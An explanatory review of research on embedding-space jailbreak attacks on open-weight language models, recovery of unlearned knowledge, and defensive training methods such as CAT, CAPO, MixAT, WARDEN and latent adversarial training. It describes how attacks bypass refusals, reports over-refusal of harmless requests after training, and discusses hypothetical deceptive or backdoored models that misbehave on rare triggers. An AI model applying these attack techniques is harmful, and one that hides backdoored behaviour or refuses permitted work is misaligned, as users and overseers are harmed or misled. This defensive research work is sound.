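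A gap of 18 points and a lag of 93 days can both be right. The lag measures how long ago the best closed models were as capable as the open model is now. If closed models have improved quickly since then, the difference in scores will be large even though the lag is short. The lag is probably more useful for judging misuse, because it implies that people can download a model roughly as capable as the best closed models of three to seven months earlier and attack it for as long as they like.

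Most people couldn't run the largest of these models at home, though, and computing gradients takes more memory than just running a model.

### The evidence on refusal

In 2024, Schwinn and colleagues attacked three ordinary chat models (Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat) and two that other researchers had hardened against attacks. Using a separate attack for each HarmBench request, they had a 100% success rate on all five models and on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the one larger model they tried.

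They compared this with four text attacks: GCG; AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm; PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt; and an adaptive attack built on a template handwritten for each model. The adaptive attack also reached 100% on the three ordinary models. On Llama 2, the other three reached between 0.5% and 34.5%.

The difference in speed was greater still. The embedding-space attack took 1.1 to 1.4 seconds on average, depending on the model, while the text attacks took between 213 and 2,216 seconds. That makes it somewhere between 180 and 2,000 times as fast. The attack is so quick because individual attacks needed only nine steps on average to get an affirmative response. (Schwinn and colleagues used A100 cards, which are data-centre hardware, so the times on a home computer would be longer.)

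The universal attack on Llama 2 succeeded for 91.6% of unseen requests. An attacker could therefore optimise the vectors once, then reuse them or share them with others who run the same model.

The 100% shouldn't be taken entirely at face value because it is a cumulative rate, with 20 chances to succeed on each request. In one case from an earlier version of the paper by Schwinn and colleagues, the success rate was 68.5% when counting only the first response that opened as intended, and 100% when counting any success along the way. Schwinn and colleagues judged responses in that version by looking for refusal phrases, so the figures don't carry over exactly.

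The appendix of the 2024 paper also describes generating 100 tokens that follow the request, the attack vectors and the target opening. This seems to mean that the testers supplied the opening, "Sure, here is" and so on, instead of leaving the model to produce it. Anyone running a model on their own computer can start its answer this way, with or without attack vectors. The paper doesn't report a run with the opening but without the vectors, which would have shown how much each contributes.

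A hundred tokens is also only about a paragraph, which is too short for most difficult procedures. One sample response in the paper answers a question about getting away with murder with a guide to committing fraud. To check whether the attack damaged the text, Schwinn and colleagues measured its perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict the text. Perplexity fell under attack for every model. This suggests that the output was not gibberish, although a phrase repeated many times would also have low perplexity. An automatic toxicity score rose significantly for Llama 2 and Mistral but not for Vicuna.

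Schwinn and colleagues take one experiment as a sign that the threat could extend to proprietary models, though they don't report testing one. They ran a universal attack on Llama 2 and then asked the compromised model to write jailbreak prompts in plain language. It wrote 200 prompts for each request, and these succeeded for 43.6% of requests, whereas the same model without the attack generally declined to write any. Having 200 tries per request also raises the success rate.

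### The evidence on forgotten knowledge

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as dangerous information, copyrighted books, or personal data that someone has asked to have deleted. If an attack can recover that knowledge, the people at risk include authors and private individuals, who may never have used the model. Schwinn and colleagues mention the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, as one reason to want reliable tests.

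Schwinn and colleagues' main test case was the Llama 2 model that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter in 2023. They had GPT-4 write 55 questions with short answers, and counted an answer as correct if it contained the right keyword. When asked for Harry's two best friends, the unlearned model named Sarah and Tom, but under attack it named Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger. The attack's target opening was only "Certainly, Harry's two best friends are", which didn't include the names.

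The best result also required what the paper calls a multi-layer attack. Normally only the last layer's output becomes text. Here, the tester also converts the hidden activations of earlier layers into tokens at each step, in case the answer appears inside the model and a later layer suppresses it.

| Model and method | Tries per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2 | 1 | 34.5% |
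| Unlearned model | 1 | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, repeated sampling | 100 | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, attack, last layer only | 20 or more | 25.5% |
| Unlearned model, attack, all layers | 20 or more, at every layer | 30.9% |
| Unlearned model, attack combined with sampling | many | 38.2% |

Schwinn and colleagues describe the 30.9% as close to the original model's 34.5%, which is 17 of 55 questions against 19. Without the attack, the unlearned model answered only 2. But the two scores aren't directly comparable, because the original model had one try at each question. The attacked model got credit if the right answer appeared in any of 20 tries, according to the main text, or any of 100, according to the appendix, and each try produced an answer from every layer. The original model would presumably also have done better with 20 tries. The last row of the table also suggests that the extra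 tries raised the score, because an unlearned model can hardly know more about Harry Potter than the model it came from.

The comparison with sampling does more to weaken the case for the attack. Schwinn and colleagues got 27.8% by asking each question 100 times with a setting that makes the responses more random. The attack beat this by about two questions, but only with all layers included, and it did slightly worse with the last layer alone. Across so many tries, a keyword might sometimes appear by chance. Testing a model never trained on the books would show how often this happens, but the paper doesn't include that control.

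So the experiment gives good evidence that the unlearning was shallow, but much weaker evidence that an embedding-space attack is needed to discover this. The attack did score far higher than two existing extraction methods that also use the model's internals, which scored 7.2% and 9.0%. Vectors optimised on a quarter of the questions also reached 28.6% on the rest, so the attack doesn't depend on being optimised for the question it is tested on.

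A second test used TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns invented facts and then unlearns some of them. Schwinn and colleagues applied two unlearning methods to Llama 2 and scored the answers with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Without an attack, the two unlearned models scored 0.28 and 0.26. Under attack, they scored between 0.49 and 0.54, and the number of vectors used in the attack made little difference. The increase is substantial, but Schwinn and colleagues don't report the model's score before unlearning, so it is hard to tell how much of the forgotten material came back. An answer can also share about half the words of the reference answer without including the key fact.

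Schwinn and colleagues cite two other 2024 papers, by Łucki and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, which also found that unlearning methods fail to remove knowledge reliably. Researchers have since used latent adversarial training to make unlearning harder to reverse.

In their last experiment, Schwinn and colleagues tried to extract training data from Llama-3-8B, which had not been trained to forget anything. They optimised a single block of vectors on 527 pairs of consecutive sentences from the first Harry Potter book, so that the model would continue the first sentence of each pair with the second. On 100 other pairs, the overlap between the model's continuation and the real sentence rose from 0.11 to 0.22.

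They call this result preliminary. Unlike the attacks on refusal, this optimisation used the real text as its target, so the vectors could have picked up the characters' names and the style of the sentences from 527 examples. That would raise the overlap on unseen sentences even if the model recalled none of them. A score of 0.22 is also far below what a reproduction of the book would score.

### Does the attack add anything to what an attacker can already do?

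One objection to treating these attacks as a threat is that someone who has a model's weights doesn't need them, because they can fine-tune the refusals away or edit the weights directly. On this view, one more method hardly changes the risk.

To compare the universal attack with fine-tuning, Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 for 50 steps on 100 of the most harmful conversations in a dataset that Anthropic had published for safety research. The fine-tuned model complied with 88.8% of the HarmBench requests in the test half. The universal attack matched that figure after 9 iterations and reached 91.6% after 20, and it used significantly less memory than fine-tuning.

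This supports the objection about as much as it answers it. The attack took less computation, but fine-tuning for 50 steps on 100 examples is already a small job, and it reduced refusals almost as much. How much less computation the attack needs is uncertain. In the earlier version of the paper, which used different requests and optimised the vectors on a quarter of them, the attack needed 30 iterations to match fine-tuning's 88.8%. The two methods also require different amounts of work per iteration, and Schwinn and colleagues tried only one fine-tuning recipe, which someone intent on misuse could improve.

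*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* has since reported that adding random noise to embeddings, with no optimisation, needs up to ten times less computation to reach a first success than previous attacks. This weakens the case that gradient-based embedding-space attacks are a distinct danger, but it also makes it harder to argue that refusal training protects an open-weight model from anyone with a little technical skill.

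To fine-tune, an attacker also has to find examples of harmful answers, which the embedding-space attack doesn't require. This doesn't look like much of an obstacle, though, since the 100 conversations came from a public dataset.

In one situation, the attack gives someone an ability that fine-tuning doesn't. A customer of a server that accepts embedding vectors can submit any they like but can't change the model's weights. The marginal-risk objection doesn't apply here, because it holds only if anyone who can supply vectors can also modify the model. It is not known how many servers give untrusted users this kind of access.

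For an attacker with their own copy, the objection seems mostly right. The better reason to study the attack is its use as a measuring tool. Suppose a developer wants to check, before releasing a model, whether it still contains instructions for something dangerous. If the developer fine-tunes the model on harmful text and it then produces the instructions, they may have come from the new training data. An embedding-space attack largely avoids this doubt because it doesn't change the weights. It also takes only about a second per request, so a developer can test thousands of requests in an afternoon.

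The measurement's meaning depends on how people will access the model. An attack with unlimited vectors realistically represents what some users of an open-weight model will do. It overstates the exposure of a model that only accepts text, because it includes inputs that customers can't send. A failed attack is also weaker evidence than a successful one, because an overfitted attack can miss knowledge the model has.

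## How does training on perturbed embeddings protect a model against text attacks?

Developers can also use embedding-space attacks for defence. They perturb the embeddings of a harmful request until the model starts to comply, then train the model to refuse despite the perturbation. A model that learns this may also refuse jailbreaks made of real text, and the training takes much less compute than generating text attacks for every batch. Experiments since 2024 suggest that this training works well against optimised suffixes like GCG's, but less reliably against reworded harmful requests.

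### Earlier work on BERT-style models

Researchers first trained on perturbed embeddings mainly to make models more accurate. In 2019, many leading language models were related to BERT, which reads a whole text and can be fine-tuned to label it, for instance as a positive or negative review. Fine-tuning such a model on a small dataset risks overfitting.

In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) studied how adversarial training affects accuracy rather than security. They perturbed word embeddings within a norm ball and trained the model to give the correct label anyway. Ordinary PGD training runs the network once for every attack step but updates the weights using only the final perturbation. The backward pass that computes the gradient for the perturbation can also compute the gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation, so FreeLB averages the weight gradients from all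 the steps and applies them in a single update.

Training with FreeLB raised BERT-base's score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4, and RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8. These gains are modest, but adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary inputs, by as much as 15% on the ImageNet photographs.

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, used perturbed embeddings to make a model's predictions smoother. They added a penalty to the usual loss:

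$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\tilde{x}_i - x_i\|_p \le \varepsilon} \ell_s\big(f(\tilde{x}_i;\theta),\, f(x_i;\theta)\big).$$

Here $x_i$ stands for the embeddings of an input, $\tilde{x}_i$ for a perturbed version, and $\ell_s$ measures how far apart the model's two predictions are. The penalty discourages the model from changing its prediction when the input moves slightly, and it doesn't use the correct label. With SMART, BERT-base's accuracy rose from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE, a small dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, but only from 92.9% to 93.0% on a much larger set of film reviews. SMART also limits how far each update can move the model's predictions, so the perturbations don't account for the whole gain.

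People still use these methods on classifiers. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a competition entry on logical reasoning, tried FreeLB on a small model and got exactly the same score as with a method that needs less compute. It dropped FreeLB for the large model because of the compute required.

### How CAT and CAPO work

In 2024, Xhonneux and colleagues applied the idea to chat models with two methods, CAT (continuous adversarial training) and CAPO (continuous adversarial preference optimisation). Both train the model on triples of a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $\hat{y}$ and a safe answer $y$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that". Unlike FreeLB, both methods use a targeted attack, with $\hat{y}$ as the target.

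For each harmful request, the training program takes ten signed gradient steps, keeping each token's perturbation within an $\ell_2$ budget of ε. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε relative to the average size of the model's embeddings, at 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B and up to 0.3 for smaller models. At 0.05, each token's embedding can presumably move by up to 5% of a typical embedding's length.

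CAT then updates the model to reduce a loss with three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAT}} = \underbrace{-\tfrac{1}{2}\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}_{\text{toward}} \; \underbrace{+\,\tfrac{1}{2}\log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away}} \; \underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)}_{\text{utility}}.$$

The "toward" loss makes the refusal more likely under attack, and the "away" loss makes the harmful answer less likely. The utility loss uses ordinary, unperturbed conversations $(x_u, y_u)$ from a public dataset to keep the model useful. There are seven of these conversations for every harmful request.

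The away loss has no lower limit, because the model can always make the harmful answer less likely. In early experiments, this loss tended to dominate training, and the resulting models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore gave the toward and away losses cut-off values, beyond which they have almost no effect.

CAPO needs no ordinary conversations. It adapts preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another relative to a frozen copy of the original model, $f_{\theta_0}$. CAPO first computes a margin:

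$$h = \log\frac{f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat{y} \mid x)}.$$

It then minimises $\big(h - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$. Xhonneux and colleagues print a minus sign in front of this loss, presumably by mistake, since minimising it would then push $h$ away from the target $\tfrac{1}{2\beta}$. The attack perturbs the request only for the model being trained, while the frozen copy receives the original.

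With β = 0.25, the target margin is 2. If the original model, without an attack, gives the refusal a thousand times the probability of the harmful answer, CAPO trains the new model until the refusal is about 7,400 times as likely under attack, since $e^2$ is roughly 7.4. Overshooting that margin also increases the loss, so training doesn't reward making the harmful answer even less likely. This helps explain why CAPO can work without a utility loss term.

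### How much cheaper the training is

R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced with HarmBench in 2024, trains a model against GCG suffixes. Even with only five GCG steps per training step, each attack takes 2,570 forward and backward passes through the model, compared with 20 for CAT and CAPO.

Xhonneux and colleagues count 165,632,000 passes over a whole training run for R2D2, 552,960 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. R2D2 therefore uses 299 times as many passes as CAPO, the factor given in their paper, and about 700 times as many as CAT. CAPO takes fewer training steps than CAT but uses more passes, because every request in its batches is harmful and needs an attack.

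The saving in money is smaller than the saving in passes. In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) estimate that training the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr costs about \$192 with R2D2 and \$20 with CAT. Passes differ in how long they take and how many can run in parallel, which may explain much of the difference between the two savings. It may be possible to reduce the cost further. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2B, CAPO with one attack step instead of ten protected the model about as well against GCG but reduced its general abilities slightly more.

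### What the tests found

Xhonneux and colleagues attacked five small open models before and after training, using the first 40 requests in HarmBench's test set. Each cell below shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after training.

| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 70 → 17.5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 12.5 |
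| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 25 → 0 | 12.5 → 0 | 40 → 0 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 75 → 5 | 60 → 0 | 87.5 → 10 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 42.5 → 5 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

After training, GCG was much less effective against every model. Protection against PAIR, which rewords the request, was uneven. CAT gave Phi-3-mini none and Mistral-7B very little.

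The protection seems to come from the perturbations themselves. Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with CAPO's loss but without perturbing the embeddings, so the model learned to say "Sorry, I can't do that" to unmodified harmful requests. This lowered GCG's success rate by 2.5 points, or one request out of 40, while training with the perturbations lowered it by 52.5 points. On Phi-3-mini, training without them raised the rate by 2.5 points.

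The comparison with R2D2 is less reliable. Xhonneux and colleagues report that on Zephyr, PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests after CAT and 40% after R2D2, a difference of 12 requests. But their appendix gives 60% for R2D2 and labels the model with the 10% result as CAPO, although the paper lists only CAT training settings for Zephyr.

Later tests don't settle whether CAT or R2D2 protects better against PAIR. Dékány and colleagues ran PAIR three times against the published CAT model and got success rates of 42.5%, 17.5% and 5%. Their success rate against R2D2 was 7.5%. But on 40 differently worded harmful requests from another benchmark, XSTest, PAIR's success rate was 87.5% against R2D2 and 0% against CAT. PAIR's results vary so much between runs that a single comparison on 40 requests isn't reliable.

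### Refusals that depend on phrasing

Training data for refusals mostly consists of blunt commands, using phrases such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that both their own models and R2D2 could learn to refuse requests based on their phrasing as well as their content. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please explain to me how to build a bomb?"

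To measure this, they wrote 40 harmless requests in the style of HarmBench. R2D2 answered 42.5% of them and Phi-3-mini with CAT answered 65%, while the other trained models answered at least 90%. They also reworded the harmful requests politely. CAT reduced the success rate of these polite requests from 52.5% to 0% on Zephyr and from 42.5% to 15% on Mistral-7B. The rate for R2D2 was 12.5%. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the judge model labelled several harmful answers as safe.

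A model that refuses almost everything in a chat can still score well on multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU. Testers often run these benchmarks without the chat template, the formatting that marks a message as coming from a user, but use the template for safety tests. With the template on, Zephyr refused none of 5,700 MMLU questions before adversarial training, 217 after CAT and 308 after R2D2.

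The effect was much larger on XSTest's 250 harmless requests, which are designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. Dékány and colleagues found that the original Zephyr complied with 98.8% of them, the CAT version with 50.8% and the R2D2 version with 33.6%. Some of the protection against jailbreaks may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse anything that looks suspicious.

### Why vectors that match no text can help against text

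Any protection CAT gives against a GCG suffix has to come from generalisation, because CAT never trains on anything like one. CAT's perturbations stay within a small ball around each embedding, which usually contains no other token, so they can't swap one word for another. They also never lengthen the request, as GCG does. Zhu and colleagues described their embedding attacker as "strictly stronger" than one limited to text because it can make changes that no text can, but this holds only for an attacker without a perturbation budget. Resistance to text attacks therefore doesn't follow automatically from CAT.

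An extension of the earlier toy example shows how this could work. The compliance score was $z = -2a + b$, and the model complied when it was above 0. Add a fourth token, (0, 1), which scores 1 and therefore works as a jailbreak. Now train the model to refuse everywhere within an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.75 from the token (1, 0). The highest score in that region is 0.25, at (0.25, 0.75), so the model has to change. Suppose that training halves its sensitivity to both coordinates but keeps the score of (1, 0) at −2:

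$$z' = -1 - a + 0.5\,b.$$

The highest score in the region is now −0.875. The jailbreak token is outside the region, but its score has also dropped, from 1 to −0.5, so the model refuses it. Training made the model less sensitive near the original request, and this lower sensitivity extended beyond the region. A more distant token at (−1, 2) would still score 1 and jailbreak the model.

The toy model is linear, so changing its slope at one point changes it everywhere. Real models are nonlinear, and training could flatten a model's response inside the perturbation ball without affecting it outside. Protection against text attacks therefore has to be tested for each model and attack. The reduced sensitivity could also explain some of the unnecessary refusals, if the model responds less to the details that make a request harmless.

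Xhonneux and colleagues cite a correlation as evidence that the protection carries over to text attacks. They trained versions of Gemma-2B with CAPO at different settings and measured the loss that an embedding-space attack and GCG each reached on every version. A higher loss means that the attack had more trouble producing its target. The two losses had a correlation of 0.99 (p = 0.0075), and they conclude that continuous attacks could be a reliable proxy for discrete ones.

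Those two figures are consistent only if the correlation is based on four models. With five, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.001. All the models were versions of Gemma-2B trained by the same method, and some of the wider set of seven from this experiment had become too cautious to be useful. A model that refuses everything will have a high loss under both attacks, so differences in general caution could produce the correlation without any closer link between resistance to embedding attacks and resistance to text attacks. The comparison also doesn't cover rewording attacks such as PAIR, where the protection was weakest.

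### A theorem about linear transformers

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) looked for a mathematical explanation by replacing the language model with a much simpler system whose behaviour they could calculate. Its input is $N$ worked examples $(x_i, y_i)$, all following the same linear rule, and one more $x$ whose $y$ it must predict. The system is a single attention layer without the usual softmax, preceded by an embedding matrix $W^E$ that multiplies each $x_i$.

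During training, an attacker shifts the embedding of each example by up to ε. At test time, the attacker instead shifts the last $M$ raw examples by up to ρ before the embedding step, which is meant to resemble a jailbreak suffix. Fu and Wang prove that the error under this second attack satisfies

$$\mathcal{R} \le \mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \varepsilon^4}\right) + \mathcal{O}(1),$$

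where $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_d$ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions. Since ε is in the denominator, training with a larger budget lowers the bound. Fu and Wang see this as the main mechanism behind continuous adversarial training.

The size of the effect depends heavily on ε. If every singular value is 1, an ε of 0.5 lowers the first term by only 6%, while an ε of 1 halves it. The second term doesn't shrink. Lowering the bound on the worst case also doesn't guarantee a lower error. The singular values may change with ε too, because they belong to the trained matrix.

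The proof covers only one linear layer and linear regression. It assumes that training starts from a particular set of weights and that embeddings have no more dimensions than the raw inputs, and it replaces the true adversarial loss with a simpler upper bound. The assumption about dimensions is probably harmless, because a language model's one-hot input vectors are much longer than its embeddings.

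A more serious problem is that the theorem models a text attack as a continuous change. The attacker can move a raw example slightly in any direction, and the embedding matrix turns this into a shift of limited size in embedding space. It isn't surprising, then, that training against small shifts in embedding space helps against small shifts in the raw example. A real attacker has to jump from one token to another, often well outside the ball, and the theorem doesn't cover such jumps. Fu and Wang argue that their system resembles a language model in its embedding step, its training goal and the attacks it faces, but this is an analogy, and the proof doesn't extend to language models.

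There is also no clear experimental evidence that a larger ε gives more protection. In the main text, Xhonneux and colleagues say that a larger ε made Gemma-2B more robust and less useful. In the appendix, they describe the opposite result for the same experiment, with GCG's loss falling and the MMLU score rising as ε grew.

### Regularising the embedding matrix

The theorem also suggests a way to improve CAT. The bound is high if some singular values are very large, which increases the numerator, or if the smallest is close to zero, which reduces the denominator. With two singular values of 1 and ε near zero, the fraction $\sum\sigma_i^4/(\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4)$ is 2. With values of 1.5 and 0.5, which have the same average, it is 82. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty on the spread of the singular values to CAT's loss and call the result ER-CAT:

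$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ER-CAT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAT}} + \beta\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big(\sigma_i - \bar{\sigma}\big)^2.$$

They tested it on 100 harmful requests, with five tries at each. They measured usefulness by how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model. The table shows percentages for CAT, then ER-CAT.

| Model | Answers preferred | GCG success | PAIR success |
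|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 36.7 → 65.1 | 12.6 → 16.4 | 7.8 → 16.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.8 → 29.1 | 7.4 → 7.6 | 12.2 → 16.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 67.5 → 65.8 | 23.6 → 15.6 | 13.4 → 4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.7 → 29.7 | 3.4 → 2.4 | 5.0 → 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.1 → 74.1 | 20.6 → 16.8 | 15.2 → 13.6 |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8 → 40.4 | 18.0 → 16.0 | 4.4 → 3.6 |

Vicuna and Mistral became much more useful but somewhat easier to attack, while Llama-2 became harder to attack and lost little usefulness. Llama-3.1 lost a third of its usefulness and gained only about one point in robustness.

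Besides adding the penalty in ER-CAT, Fu and Wang gave the adversarial losses a weight of only 0.1, compared with 0.5 in CAT. Putting less weight on refusals would by itself make a model more useful and easier to attack, which is what happened to Vicuna and Mistral. The lower weight doesn't explain the improvement on Llama-2, where the penalty may have helped. They reported no results for β below 0.2, so their results don't show what the lower weight achieves without the penalty. Changing β between 0.2 and 1 made little difference.

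The table also shows that CAT can make a model's answers much worse. The judge preferred Mistral's answers 91% of the time before CAT and 16% after. On MMLU, Xhonneux and colleagues had measured a drop of less than four points for an earlier version of Mistral-7B.

### Adding real text to the training

Dékány and colleagues argue that continuous training alone leaves models open to many text attacks. They tried seven kinds of attack on each request, counting the plain request as one, and measured how often at least one succeeded. CAT reduced this rate only from 90% to 82.5% on Llama-3-8B, and from 100% to 92.5% on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. GCG's success rate on the Qwen model fell from 70% to 5%, so most of the remaining successes must have come from other attacks, such as PAIR, which still worked on 72.5% of requests.

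Their remedy, MixAT, begins with a reworded request instead of the original. The rewordings come from PAP, a method that uses 40 persuasion strategies to make harmful requests sound reasonable. MixAT then perturbs the embeddings of the reworded request within an $\ell_2$ ball, as CAT does. If $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of rewordings, the model trains on

$$\hat{x} = x' + \delta, \qquad x' \in \mathcal{R}(x), \quad \|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

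By default, half the training batches use reworded requests and half use the originals, and both are perturbed. The results on Zephyr, again in per cent, show what each component contributes.

| Training | GCG | PAP | PAIR | At least one attack | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 87.5 | 97.5 | 100 | 98.8 |
| CAT (perturbations only) | 5 | 40 | 42.5 | 70 | 50.8 |
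| Rewordings only | 55 | 2.5 | 15 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| MixAT | 12.5 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 74.0 |
| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 2.5 | 0 | 5 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

Training on perturbations protected well against suffix attacks, and training on rewordings protected well against rewording attacks, but neither protected well against the other kind. This fits the picture of a ball around each request. Small perturbations of a blunt command don't reach a politely argued version of it, so MixAT puts a ball around the argued version too by perturbing the rewording itself. When Dékány and colleagues instead trained on rewordings and perturbed originals in separate batches, at least one attack succeeded on 22.5% of requests, compared with 15% for MixAT.

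MixAT's advantage over CAT is larger than the noise. Over three rounds of attacks, at least one attack succeeded on an average of 55% of requests against the CAT model and 15% against the MixAT model. The abstract's figure of under 20% doesn't hold for every model, since attacks succeeded on 25% of requests against Llama-3-8B trained with MixAT. That model also answered only 40% of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 48.4% for the CAT version.

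Training Zephyr with MixAT cost about \$11, compared with \$20 for CAT, because MixAT used fewer training steps and its rewordings cost less than a dollar per run. Adding even a small share of GCG suffixes raised MixAT's cost to about \$80.

### Giving hard examples more weight

CAT and CAPO average the loss over all harmful requests in a batch, so a few requests on which the model still fails can be outweighed by many that it already refuses. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replace the average with a formula that emphasises the failures. Their method, WARDEN, doesn't change the attack. If $L_i$ is the adversarial loss on example $i$, WARDEN minimises

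$$\lambda r + (\lambda+\kappa)\,\log\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\!\Big(\frac{L_i}{\lambda+\kappa}\Big)$$

over both the model's weights and $\lambda \ge 0$. The constant $r$ limits how unevenly the formula can weight the examples, and κ keeps the calculation stable. Take two examples with losses of 1 and 3. If λ + κ is 10, their shares of the gradient are 45% and 55%, close to a plain average. If it is 1, the harder example gets 88%.

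WARDEN improved CAPO most. Across direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, the average attack success rate fell from 44.1% to 20.6% on Mistral-7B, and the share of harmless requests answered barely changed. On Zephyr the average fell from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%, so the model may simply refuse more often. The improvements to CAT were smaller, for example from 10% to 5.6% on Mistral-7B.

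Zhang and colleagues used the same 40-request format as the earlier papers but left out PAIR and PAP, the attacks that had exposed CAT's main weakness. Giving more weight to hard examples can help only with failures that appear in training, and perturbing the embeddings of a blunt command doesn't produce a reworded request. They also combined WARDEN with MixAT, whose training data includes rewordings. On Zephyr, this reduced the average attack success rate from 1.25% to zero, or about two fewer successful attacks out of 160.

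## What is latent adversarial training?

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs a model's hidden activations instead of its embeddings. While the model processes an ordinary request, the training program adds vectors chosen to make it misbehave to the residual stream at one or more layers. The program then updates the weights so that the model behaves well despite these vectors. LAT is meant to fix failures that developers have no examples of, such as an undiscovered backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave).

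### Origins in computer vision

Researchers first perturbed hidden layers in image classifiers, mainly to prevent overfitting. In *Regularizing deep networks using efficient layerwise adversarial training*, Sankaranarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2018) did this with very deep networks on datasets as large as ImageNet. Their networks became more accurate on test images and resisted adversarial images to some extent, although they had not trained on any. The method added little computation to training.

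In *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, Park and Lee (2021) tried to make adversarial training faster. PGD needs several passes through the network for every attack. The fast gradient sign method takes a single signed step, but training against such attacks doesn't always work. Computing the gradient for an image's pixels also produces the gradients at every hidden layer, because the program works backwards through those layers. Park and Lee used these gradients to perturb the hidden layers in one step, which takes about as much computation as the fast gradient sign method.

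A signed step of size ε raises the loss by roughly ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Training on the perturbed activations therefore also penalises that sum, which makes the loss smoother around each example. Park and Lee attribute the method's reliability to this effect.

### The alignment proposal

In AI safety, the idea grew out of a worry that a future model might behave well throughout training and then fail badly on some rare input. Adversarial training can prevent this only if the adversary can produce that input. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) discusses an example from Paul Christiano, in which a deceptive model misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a large number that nobody has factored. No adversary could write such an input during training, but somebody might publish the factors later. A model could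 also wait until a certain year, such as 2030, to misbehave.

Christiano proposed making the adversary's job easier. It would only have to describe a kind of situation in which the model misbehaves, which he called a pseudo-input, without constructing an example. Hubinger turned this into a training penalty. If α is the description and $x$ an input the model meets after deployment, the penalty is

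$$P\big(\alpha(x)\big)\cdot P\big(\text{unacceptable behaviour on } x \mid \alpha(x)\big).$$

The first factor gives less weight to situations that are unlikely to arise. In Hubinger's scheme, a more capable version of the model would find α and estimate both probabilities. This would require much better tools for understanding what happens inside a model.

LAT is a simpler way to relax the problem. The adversary directly sets the hidden activations that a dangerous input might produce, and doesn't need to know what the input would be. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested this on language models and credit earlier posts by Christiano, Hubinger and Adam Jermyn. (Casper and colleagues published the final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.)

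A small example shows how this could remove a backdoor. Suppose that one coordinate $s$ of a model's hidden activations is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and that the model misbehaves when

$$z = ws - 2$$

is above 0. At first $w$ is 4, so the trigger gives a score of 2. The training data doesn't contain the trigger, so $s$ is always 0 and the score is always −2. An ordinary training step changes $w$ in proportion to $s$, which means that it doesn't change $w$ at all, however long training lasts.

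An adversary that can move $s$ by up to 0.75 raises the score to 1, so the model misbehaves and the training step lowers $w$. Once $w$ has fallen to 1, the real trigger gives a score of only −1, so the backdoor no longer works, even though nobody found the trigger.

This works only if the adversary can reach the switch, which a real model might spread over many coordinates and layers, or a deceptive model might hide. The adversary's changes must also be limited, because with enough freedom near the output it could make any model produce any word, and training a model to resist that would teach it nothing useful.

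### Untargeted and targeted objectives

Casper and colleagues split the model into two functions at the layer they perturb. The function $f$ turns text into hidden activations, and $g$ turns those activations into output probabilities. With θ standing for all the weights, the goal is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

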